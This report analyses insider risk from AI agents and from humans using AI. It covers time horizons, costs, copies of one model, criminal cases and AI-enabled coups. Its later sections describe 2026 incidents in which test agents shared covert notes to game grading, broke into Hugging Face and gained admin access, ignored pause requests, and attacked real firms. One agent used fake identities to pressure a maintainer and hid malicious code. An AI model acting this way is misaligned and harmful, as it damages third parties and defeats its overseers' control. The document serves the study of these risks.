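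Real work is also messier than these tests. METR describes its tasks as self-contained, with clear success criteria that software can check, and it compares agents with people who lack background knowledge, such as a new hire. Time horizons also differ by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its ordinary screen and menus. METR later said that progress was exponential in other fields too, but at different absolute levels.

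Based on the work its researchers do, OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents improved on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and on tasks that would take four to eight. The last two rows below are a rough calculation that treats those tasks as taking three and six hours and draws the curve above through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
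| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

Two points are too few to test the curve, and both 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the October estimate of the 50% horizon is a small fraction of the 16-hour limit of METR's tests. The calculation also suggests that agents became much more useful on long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Naam reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he argues that at 80% success the horizon for real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam is a critic of forecasts that superintelligence is only a few years away, and a few months of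 data from one company cannot settle the argument.

An AI insider probably falls between the two kinds of measurement. Wiping a set of servers resembles a test task because it is self-contained and either works or doesn't, while keeping a false set of accounts for a year is messy work that depends on what colleagues ask.

### Money in place of fatigue

The munitions workers Pencavel studied got less done per hour when they worked very long weeks. An AI agent is as productive in its hundredth hour as in its first if it keeps track of the job, but somebody has to pay for every hour. Martin and Mercer note that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, while today's models need data centres that use orders of magnitude more power.

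In one experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, money became the binding limit because GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money trying out ideas and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. The Claude agents spent too little. Their own reviews had rejected their papers, and they could check their remaining budget at any moment, yet both finished with more than half of it unspent, so more money would not have helped them.

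GPT-5.6 Sol costs roughly $60 an hour to run. If an hour of its work could replace the hypothetical hour of human work per victim in the Philip Cummings case, the work for all 30,000 victims would cost about $1.8 million. That is more than he earned but a small part of the losses.

A tired human insider can get more attention on a task only by bringing in an accomplice, whereas an AI agent is limited by cost, and more money buys more instances at once. An AI agent inside a company also spends the company's money. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day in October 2026, at the prices it charges customers. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, up from $11,000 one month earlier, according to TechRadar. An unauthorised job costing $500 a day would add about 2% to a $23,000 bill, but it would be easy to notice in a small firm that spends $50 a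 day on AI.

### The plan with four skills and 2,000 hours

Most firms employed no one who could carry out the plan that needed four unrelated skills and 2,000 hours of hidden work, because that combination is so rare among people. If an AI model has the four skills, every instance of it has them, so a firm that runs fifty instances has fifty with the skills for the plan. If the model lacks the fourth skill, an update can add it to every instance overnight.

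Rarity therefore no longer protects the firm, but the agent still has to complete the whole plan. The plan takes 2,000 hours of human work, 125 times as long as the longest tasks that METR could measure reliably in mid-2026, so the agent would have to divide it. Suppose the plan has five stages and the agent succeeds at each one 80% of the time. It would then complete all five in 33% of its attempts (0.8⁵). Even the 80% is generous, because each stage would contain 400 hours of human work, still far more than the tasks METR could measure. A person with the same success rate would also have a 33% chance, but the human version of the example didn't allow for failure.

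An agent needs to be more reliable at each step to complete a longer plan. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, and estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. If the steps were independent and an agent had a 95% chance of succeeding at each one, it would complete the attack less than one time in five. To complete it in half of its attempts, it would need a chance of about 98% at each step.

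Repeating the five-stage plan would help an agent less than a simple calculation suggests, because real attempts are not independent and they have downsides. If each attempt were independent and had no downside, an agent that tried ten times would have a 1 − 0.67¹⁰, or about 98%, chance of succeeding at least once.

Repeated tries are not independent because an agent tends to fail at the same tasks each time. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each try had had an independent 50% chance of success, ten tries would have solved 99.9% of the tasks. Given these results, even unlimited tries would solve only about two thirds. A different model might solve some of the rest.

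Repeated attempts are risky because a failure can alert someone. Suppose each failure of the five-stage plan carries a 20% risk of discovery, which ends the scheme. The agent then succeeds within ten tries 71% of the time, compared with 98% without that risk. If the risk is 50%, it succeeds 49% of the time, and further tries add almost nothing because it will almost certainly have succeeded or been caught by then. A failure may also use up the opportunity without revealing anything, for example when a payment system locks an account after a wrong entry.

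Retrying a single stage is much more effective than restarting the plan. With up to three independent tries at each stage, the agent would pass each one 99.2% of the time and complete all five 96% of the time. But the agent has to recognise that a stage has failed and then do something different, and Kirgis and colleagues found their agents weak at this. The agents repeatedly requested reviews of their papers, were rejected, and responded with caveats and small corrections when the approach itself was the problem. Their strong engineering suggests that they would recover better from a crashed program, where the failure is obvious, than from a forged invoice that a clerk has set aside to ask about without telling them.

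### One insider or many?

The definition of the individual limit assumes that insiders can be counted. People are easy to count, but one model can run as any number of instances, so the limit depends on what counts as one insider. If each instance is an insider, the limit is what a single run can achieve before its context fills or its errors accumulate. If all the instances working towards a shared goal are one insider, the limit depends mostly on the money available, the model's reliability and how well the work can be divided among instances.

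If a tenth of the 2,000-hour plan has to happen in order and the rest can be split evenly among instances, a hundred instances working at a human pace would need 200 hours for the first part and 18 for the second, or 218 in all. A thousand instances would still need about 202 hours. Beyond a certain point extra copies add almost nothing, and losing track of the job does the most damage in the part that has to happen in order.

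Copies of an AI system avoid some of the coordination costs that Becker and Murphy described. They don't demand a larger share of the money, and one copy can pass notes to another without first winning its trust. But they still misinform one another, as the made-up results in the research experiment show, and checking takes time and tokens.

It is less clear whether copies would all join a harmful plan. Two instances of a model share the same training, but their instructions and the documents in front of them can make them act quite differently. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents sent their drafts to a separate reviewing instance that could see only the finished paper and a review form. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. No one had asked the instances to cooperate against their users, so the experiment is weak evidence about collusion, but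 it does show that an instance with a separate role need not approve another instance's work. The reviewer was still more lenient than the human experts, and it listed the experts' most serious objections among many minor ones.

For most safeguards, it makes sense to count instances as one insider if they pursue the same plan and none of them is likely to report the others. Two instances that an attacker has hijacked with the same planted command are therefore one insider, even if they work in different departments and use different accounts. Instances that do unrelated jobs for unrelated managers count as separate insiders until something leads them to pursue a plan together.

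Large numbers of instances are also harder to supervise. A company has too many customers to watch, so it protects itself from them with fixed rules in software. Its engineers need wide access but are few, so it relies more on colleagues to review their work. AI agents that do engineers' jobs would need an engineer's access and could be as numerous as customers. If a security team of 50 watches 10,000 employees, each member is responsible for 200 people. If every employee then runs five agents, each member is responsible for 1,200 people and agents. The team could use AI to watch the agents, but it would then depend on the monitoring instances not having the same fault they are looking for.

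In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI system would also be enough to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. His estimate was about a hypothetical system and rested on speculative assumptions about computing, but his reasoning that training a model takes far more computing than running one copy still applies.

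Copying also changes how risk is spread. Suppose each of a firm's 10,000 employees has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of turning malicious. The firm should expect one malicious insider on average and has a 37% chance of having none. Now suppose it runs 10,000 instances of one model, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hidden fault makes all of them malicious. The average is still one malicious insider per firm, but 9,999 firms in 10,000 would have none and the remaining firm would have 10,000. The first firm could dismiss its malicious employee, but a firm with the faulty model would have to withdraw it everywhere and lose all the work it was doing. Real cases would fall somewhere in between, because instances differ in their instructions and surroundings, and employees sometimes share a grievance.

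## How much more can a human insider do with AI help?

A dishonest employee who uses an AI system can combine their own access with the system's skills and working time. Prosecutors and AI companies have described people who used AI to do things they apparently could not have done alone. Researchers comparing people with and without AI found large gains on some computer work but no clear gain on a long laboratory procedure. The gains shrank when other people had to review or use the results.

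### The Akhter brothers

On 18 February 2025, a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 US government agencies dismissed the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter in an online meeting, after discovering that Sohaib had a felony conviction. A grand jury indicted both men that November, and officials announced the case in December, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases* (2025). Prosecutors revised the charges in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), alleging that the brothers asked an AI tool for database commands they needed but did not know. The indictment also gives a timeline of the first hour.

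| Time | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|
| 4:50 pm | The company disables Sohaib's account. Muneeb's connection stays open |
| 4:56 | Muneeb locks other users out of a government database and orders its deletion |
| 4:58 | He deletes a Department of Homeland Security database |
| 4:59 | He asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs after deleting databases |
| 5:44 | He asks how to clear the logs on a Windows server |
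| 5:52 | About 96 databases are gone |

That is one database every 35 seconds. But both of the listed questions are about hiding the deletions, and the first came three minutes after the deletions began. Muneeb was convicted in 2015 of breaking into a protected computer, and prosecutors say he later wrote his own scripts to try out stolen passwords. He evidently knew how to destroy a database. The AI tool may have taught him how to hide the deletions, though a web search might have done the same. Prosecutors say the brothers deleted event logs, yet investigators could still reconstruct the hour almost to the minute. The questions to the AI tool became evidence.

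Access explains the difference between the brothers better than AI does. Both had worked for the same company, and either could have consulted a chatbot. Sohaib tried to log in five minutes after his dismissal and failed, while Muneeb succeeded at the same moment because nobody had revoked his access.

A jury convicted Sohaib on 7 May 2026 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms. He faced up to 21 years in prison, with sentencing set for 9 September. The US Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, did not mention the AI tool, so the conviction does not settle how much the tool helped. Muneeb signed a plea deal but later wrote letters from prison trying to withdraw it, according to Sims's *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*.

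### Enough skill to get hired

For years, Western companies have unknowingly hired North Koreans who pose as remote workers from other countries and earn money for their government. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a group of them who used the company's Claude models to get technical jobs and then to do the work. They used Claude to prepare for interviews and to help them during live coding tests. About 80% of their use seemed to be for jobs they already had, and 61% of their activity was building the parts of websites that visitors see.

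Anthropic concluded that these workers could not write code, fix faults or write a professional email by themselves. North Korea used to train such workers for years at its leading universities, so it could send out only as many as it had trained. Anthropic argues that AI has removed that limit, and that each worker can now probably hold several jobs at once.

The evidence that these workers depended entirely on AI is suggestive but incomplete. Anthropic could see what they asked Claude, but competent programmers also ask how to set up unfamiliar software. Some of the questions point to real gaps in knowledge, such as how to use Outlook or what a smiley emoticon means. Anthropic doesn't say how many workers there were or how many jobs each one held, and it has no comparison with similar workers who lacked AI.

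The scheme also worked before AI models could do much of a programmer's job. Christina Chapman kept employers' laptops running in her Arizona home so that remote workers abroad would appear to be in the United States. The scheme placed workers at more than 300 American companies, mostly between 2020 and 2023, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. AI might have replaced the workers' training, but someone would still have had to receive the laptops and plug them in.

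Job interviews are another safeguard that relies on human limits. Interviewers assume that a candidate who solves a problem has the skill to solve it, and employers grant access on that basis. These workers used skill borrowed from AI to get access that an AI model could not have given them directly. Once hired, they mostly seem to have done the job and collected the salary. Anthropic does not describe them stealing data or sabotaging anything, though their access would have let them try.

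### One person doing a team's work

The same Anthropic report describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude searched for weak entry points and helped the criminal break in. It also chose which data to take and read victims' financial accounts to work out how much each could pay. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

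Edward Snowden's web crawler copied documents for him but could not judge them. In this case the software also did some of the judging, which is why Anthropic writes that one operator can now have the impact of a whole criminal team. Anthropic does not say how many victims paid or how long the same work would have taken without Claude. It does say that the criminal gave Claude written guidance on preferred methods, which suggests the criminal already knew something about this kind of crime.

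This criminal was an outsider, so some of Claude's work went into gaining access that an insider would already have. Insiders usually have only one employer to steal from, so they would benefit from AI's help in sorting that employer's files but not from its ability to attack 17 targets at once.

Legitimate software work offers a larger example. In July 2026, an engineer directing AI agents was credited with porting Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, in 11 days. Porting software means rewriting it for a different language or system. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, so the work averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day. Reading that much in ten hours would mean reading more than one line every second, so the engineer could not have read the whole result carefully.

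A software port is unusually easy to check without reading the code, because the old program shows what the new one should do, and software can run the same tests on both. An insider who wants to delete files has a similarly clear test of success, but one who forges a set of accounts has no such test and finds out whether the forgery is good enough only when an auditor looks at it.

### Novices in a laboratory

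Anecdotes don't show how many people tried the same thing with AI and failed, so researchers need trials that randomly assign people to work with or without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial yet in a working biology laboratory. It gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

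The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the effect of AI is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction in the success rate of about three-quarters to a 2.6-fold increase. Even at the top of that range, only about 17% of novices with AI would succeed.

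Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, much higher than the rates they observed. At the observed rate without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The partial results favour AI. People succeeded most often at growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. People with AI also got further through the tasks, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is weaker evidence than the main outcome because they chose the analysis after seeing how rarely people succeeded.

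The participants' behaviour suggests why AI helped so little. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the hardest task, and a novice has no way to notice these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to write down, but a video can at least show someone doing the work.

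Novices did far better with AI on biology problems they could solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices such problems. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results, although the experts worked without AI and had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

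The models often scored higher working alone than the novices did using them, which suggests that a human partner doesn't always help. A novice who overrules a correct answer makes the result worse. A dishonest employee who knows nothing about a subject might therefore do best to leave the decisions to the model, though they wouldn't know when it was wrong.

### Programmers who wrote much more and released a little more

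Software developers are closer to the typical technical insider, and their work leaves records that researchers can follow. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing those who took up AI tools with similar developers over time. Commits, which are saved changes to code, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total rise to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

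The gains were smaller for finished products than for coding. According to MIT Sloan's account of the findings, the 180% rise in coding led to 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The number of new apps in the main app stores rose moderately, and total use of apps did not rise. People may adopt a new tool because they are starting a busy project, and matching can only partly correct for that. This would tend to exaggerate the gains.

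Demirer and colleagues explain the fading by weak links. A release needs somebody to decide what to build, test it and approve it, and extra code is a poor substitute for any of that. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. The standard formula for production with a constant elasticity shows what such a low figure implies:

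Y = (w × H⁻³ + (1 − w) × A⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is output, H is human effort and A is AI effort, all starting at 1, and w is the weight of human effort in the job. The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. The weights below are made up to show the pattern.

| Weight of human effort | Output if AI effort doubles | Output with unlimited AI effort |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.21 times | 1.26 times |
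| 10% | 1.68 times | 2.15 times |
| 1% | 1.96 times | 4.64 times |

If human effort has half the weight, no amount of AI raises output by more than about a quarter. An insider's gain therefore depends on how much of the plan only a person can do. That share is probably small for deleting databases and larger for a fraud that requires the insider to reassure a suspicious colleague in person.

The last and steepest fall in the Demirer figures is a poor guide to sabotage, because a logic bomb does not need users. An app has to attract them, and their attention is limited, so total use may stay flat however many apps appear. The fall fits fraud better, since a clerk has to accept each false invoice.

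Reviewers are another bottleneck, and some companies deal with it by having people review less of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output. Pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can check before they enter the shared code, rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and AI reviews rose from about 19% to about 84%.

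If those shares apply to the same starting period, then for every 100 changes the company made in early 2025, 11 of them without human review, it later made about 300, with about 99 unreviewed. The number of unreviewed changes grew ninefold while output grew threefold. A malicious change could have hidden among many more unreviewed changes, even if its author had never used AI. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. An AI reviewer might catch a malicious change that a tired colleague would miss, but the study did not test this.

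The company's reversals per developer also rose less than its pull requests per developer (1.4 times versus 1.8 times). That is mildly reassuring about honest mistakes, but a carefully hidden backdoor would not prompt a team to reverse a change.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a related pattern in the public software projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap vanished when the researchers weighted each contributor equally, so a few very active people account for it. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. The same group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so these developers already worked with less review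 than their colleagues, and AI seems to have widened the difference.

### Why the cases and the trials disagree

Case reports leave out the people who failed. In the laboratory trial, four members of the AI group completed the whole core sequence. A company could write a striking and accurate report about those four novices doing advanced biology with AI, but readers would need the results from the other group to learn that five people completed the sequence without it. Anthropic's investigators also have no record of criminals who gave up on Claude and went back to their old methods, and the company sells the model whose power the cases illustrate.

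The age of the models explains less of the disagreement than it might seem. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, the month in which Anthropic published its report, and Zhang and colleagues used models of the same generation. Similar models therefore produced large gains on computer-based tasks and small or uncertain gains in laboratory work. Age does matter when applying the trial to the present, because models have improved a great deal since then and no randomised trial of novices in a laboratory has yet tested the 2026 ones. Better models would probably give fewer wrong sequences, but they would still have to convey manual skills through words or pictures.

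The people also differ. Muneeb Akhter had broken into computers before and needed an answer to a narrow question. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts gain more from AI in practice because they can ask precise questions and spot bad answers. If so, their trial understates how much AI could help a trained laboratory worker who lacks one technique. Such a worker is also more likely to be an insider than a student with no laboratory experience.

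With AI help, the number of capable insiders grows far faster than the harm any one of them can do. The plan in the earlier example needs four unrelated skills, each held by 5% of staff. Most firms with 10,000 employees would have nobody with all four, but if AI reliably supplied any two missing skills, about 140 people at such a firm would qualify. If one of the four were a manual skill that AI could not supply, but AI could supply the other three, all 500 people with the manual skill would qualify.

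AI could similarly reduce the hours an insider needs. If it did 90% of the plan's 2,000 hours of work, an insider who hid ten hours a week would finish in 20 weeks, well within the 12 months that the average fraud goes undetected. That assumes the insider spends no extra time on instructions and corrections. An agent working alone tended to miss its own failed steps. A human partner can catch some of them, but only in fields the partner understands.

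### Could a few people do without their staff?

The insiders discussed so far were employees, contractors or criminals working for themselves. AI could help people at the top most, because their plans have always needed many others to carry them out. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) make this argument about heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI companies in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought.

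Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that nobody has ever seized or held a country alone. Rulers need soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the ministries, and all of them can refuse. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, officers of an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI systems better than the best human experts could do the work of these soldiers and officials, so a leader would no longer need their consent. They identify three dangers. Leaders might openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone might build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a small group might keep the most powerful capabilities, such as cyber attack and weapons design, to itself.

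The strongest objection is that AI may replace nearly all of a leader's staff and still leave some jobs that only people can do, such as guarding the data centres, repairing the machines and physically holding a building. The people who do those jobs can still refuse. In software, very large gains in one part of the work produced modest gains in the finished product, which supports this objection. The systems that Davidson and colleagues describe also do not exist yet, and a country would first have to hand over its ministries and weapons to them, which would give opponents time to object.

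AI could make a coup much more likely even while people still held some of the essential jobs, although those people could still stop it. Suppose each person a leader needs has an independent 10% chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops the plan. With 1,000 essential people the plan has practically no chance, with 100 it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, and with ten it succeeds 35% of the time. Real refusals are not independent, because officers watch what other officers do, and a leader who needs only ten people can choose the ten most loyal.

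The handover to AI need not look like preparation for a coup, either. The software company with 802 developers cut back human review because its reviewers could not keep up with the volume. For the same reason, a ministry might replace the officials who could refuse an order with AI, years before anyone wanted to give that order.

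## What still limits an AI system that misuses its access?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that AI agents they were testing had attacked real organisations or people. The agents had plenty of technical skill. They were held back mostly by access they could not get, people who refused to help them and computers that stopped running them.

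All three organisations were measuring how well agents could attack computer systems, and had switched off safeguards that ordinary customers' versions have. The incidents are therefore good evidence of what agents can do, but not of how often agents in everyday use would do it. The agents were also insiders only at the organisations testing them.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it, each supposedly working alone. Some of the tasks may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Stuck agents found a place on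 OpenAI's internal systems where they could leave notes for other agents, and began working together on ways to cheat.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to learn how OpenAI would mark their answers.

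| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal OpenAI service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who lead the response in July do not grasp how far it goes |
| 4 July | Heavy traffic from agents crashes the service |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages. Agents set up a new message board |
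| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop running at about the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took full control of one. They also obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging platform. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a group of research computers. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

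OpenAI did little to stop the attack on Hugging Face while it was going on. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed the coordinating agents, because so many stopped at once. Hugging Face shut out the others. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI later asked for the stolen credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been.

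The agents' aim also limited the damage. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026). A saboteur with the same control of the servers could have deleted what was on them.

Skill mattered, because the agents found and combined several previously unknown security flaws. Working time mattered too, since some agents ran for days. But the number of agents probably mattered most. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Three hours after the first message on the new board, 53 agents had posted to it. The agent that started the board later passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget, which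 went on to direct hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would help the group. A human ringleader would struggle to recruit accomplices that quickly, or to find people so willing to sacrifice their own chances for the group.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. Nearly all were copies of one internal research model, so it is reasonable to count them roughly as one insider. But some refused. OpenAI quotes one agent that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning and another that told a fellow agent not to email the owner of a dataset from the exploited systems without explicit consent.

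### The three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open.

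In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the made-up company in the exercise. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model eventually recognised in every run that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public website, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further in. The website's security systems removed the package after about an hour. In the remaining run, an internal test model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the target was real and stopped by itself.

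The break-ins needed no rare skill. Anthropic says its models relied on basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, rather than complex flaws. Speed and persistence helped with scanning 9,000 targets, but the runs did not work together. The number of runs still mattered, because an event that happens once in 23,500 runs is likely to occur in 141,006.

The victims' vigilance did little to limit these agents. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

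### AISI's 122 test runs

AISI tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, for a total of 122 runs. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, although it accounted for only 43 of the runs. Ten runs is about 8% of the total, some 2,000 times Anthropic's rate, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, counted attempts as well as break-ins, and in some runs set up the task so badly that the agent wrongly concluded it had no legitimate solution.

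In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer still refused. In another case, a member of the public who suspected some code opened it in an isolated environment.

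The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI found no real-world harm, but warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

One agent combined programming, background research and persuasion, which might take two or three people in a human gang. The persuasion failed, though experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found AI models better than champion debaters at changing strangers' opinions. Unlike a person chatting about government policy, the maintainer had a piece of code to inspect. The number of instances played a small part. One agent left public offers of help and accounts that others could reuse, and later agents found and used them.

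### Access and authority

All the agents started with little more than a computer and a task, which would have been a strong limit if it had held. OpenAI's agents broke through it, and at Anthropic it failed because people had left open a connection they thought was closed.

Martin and Mercer point out that human insiders typically acquire more access than their jobs give them. They expect that an AI insider could do the same by impersonating someone, breaking into systems or persuading people, for example by telling a manager that it cannot do its work without wider permissions. In the incidents, breaking in worked at Hugging Face, but impersonation and persuasion failed against the software maintainer.

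Limits on authority held up better than limits on access. AISI's agent could write the code and argue for it, but only the maintainer could approve it. This protection lasts as long as a person makes the decision and has time to review the code. At the company with 802 developers, automatic approval had begun to replace human review for some changes. For those changes, an agent would have had to get past only another piece of software.

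### Physical presence

Martin and Mercer note that AI systems are limited in what they can physically do "at least, for now", but that robots and drones are quickly closing the gap. None of the incidents involved physical damage, so they provide little evidence of how strong this limit is against a determined system.

A related limit is that software usually has no bank account or phone. In one small test of this limit, Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its package, and the email provider required a phone number. It looked for a free number, then tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, and failed each time. A person could have bought one in a shop. Mythos 5 then found another email provider that did not require a number.

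Requiring a physical step slowed the agent down, but stopped it only as long as there was no way around that step. Such a requirement protects a locked laboratory better than a website. It is also much weaker when a human insider works with the system, because the person can do the physical work, as Christina Chapman did when she looked after laptops for remote workers abroad. The scheme is then limited again by what one person can carry, sign for and plug in.

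### Tacit and local knowledge

Most of the novices in the laboratory trial failed because they lacked tacit knowledge, even with AI help. An AI agent that can't do physical work meets this limit less often because it seldom gets as far as laboratory work. In an office, it is likely to lack local knowledge, such as how the auditors really work or which clerk reads every invoice.

OpenAI's agents were badly wrong about how their work would be marked. They had worked out how to produce the correct flags within hours. But from a published description of ExploitGym, they concluded that the marking would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent days trying to fool that check and attacked Hugging Face to learn more about it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

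Mythos 5 made a comparable mistake. Early in its run, it reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then decided the internet was fake, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

Lack of knowledge did not make either system safe. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they were mistaken, and better-informed agents would have had less reason to attack it. Lack of local knowledge should hinder a long fraud, which depends on knowing what colleagues will accept, but it can make careless damage more likely.

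This limit should also shrink the longer an AI system is in the job. The test agents knew nothing at the start about the places they attacked, whereas a company's own agent may be able to read years of emails, meeting notes and audit reports. It could learn more about the office in an afternoon than a new employee does in a year, apart from what nobody wrote down.

### Unreliability over long tasks

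Agents become less reliable as tasks get longer, but a group can partly make up for this by sharing what works. Suppose a plan has four steps and any one agent has a 1% chance of completing each. An agent working alone would complete all four about once in 100 million attempts. If 700 agents try each step and any that succeeds tells the others how, the chance of passing a step is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or 99.9%, and the group completes the plan more than 99% of the time.

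These made-up figures overstate the agents' chances, because copies of one model tend to fail at the same things. If one step in three were beyond every copy, the group would complete all four steps only about 20% of the time. The agents at OpenAI were working on many different tasks, so they approached the problem from different starting points, which may have helped.

Working as a group also caused errors. OpenAI describes agents that blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. A single agent's caution can also be lost in a group, as an instruction can be lost during a long task. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover those systems, but it stopped hesitating after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

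Many agents working at once can also attract attention in ways that a lone insider copying a few files a week would not. In early July, the agents' traffic crashed an OpenAI service, which started a security investigation a week before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Computing budget

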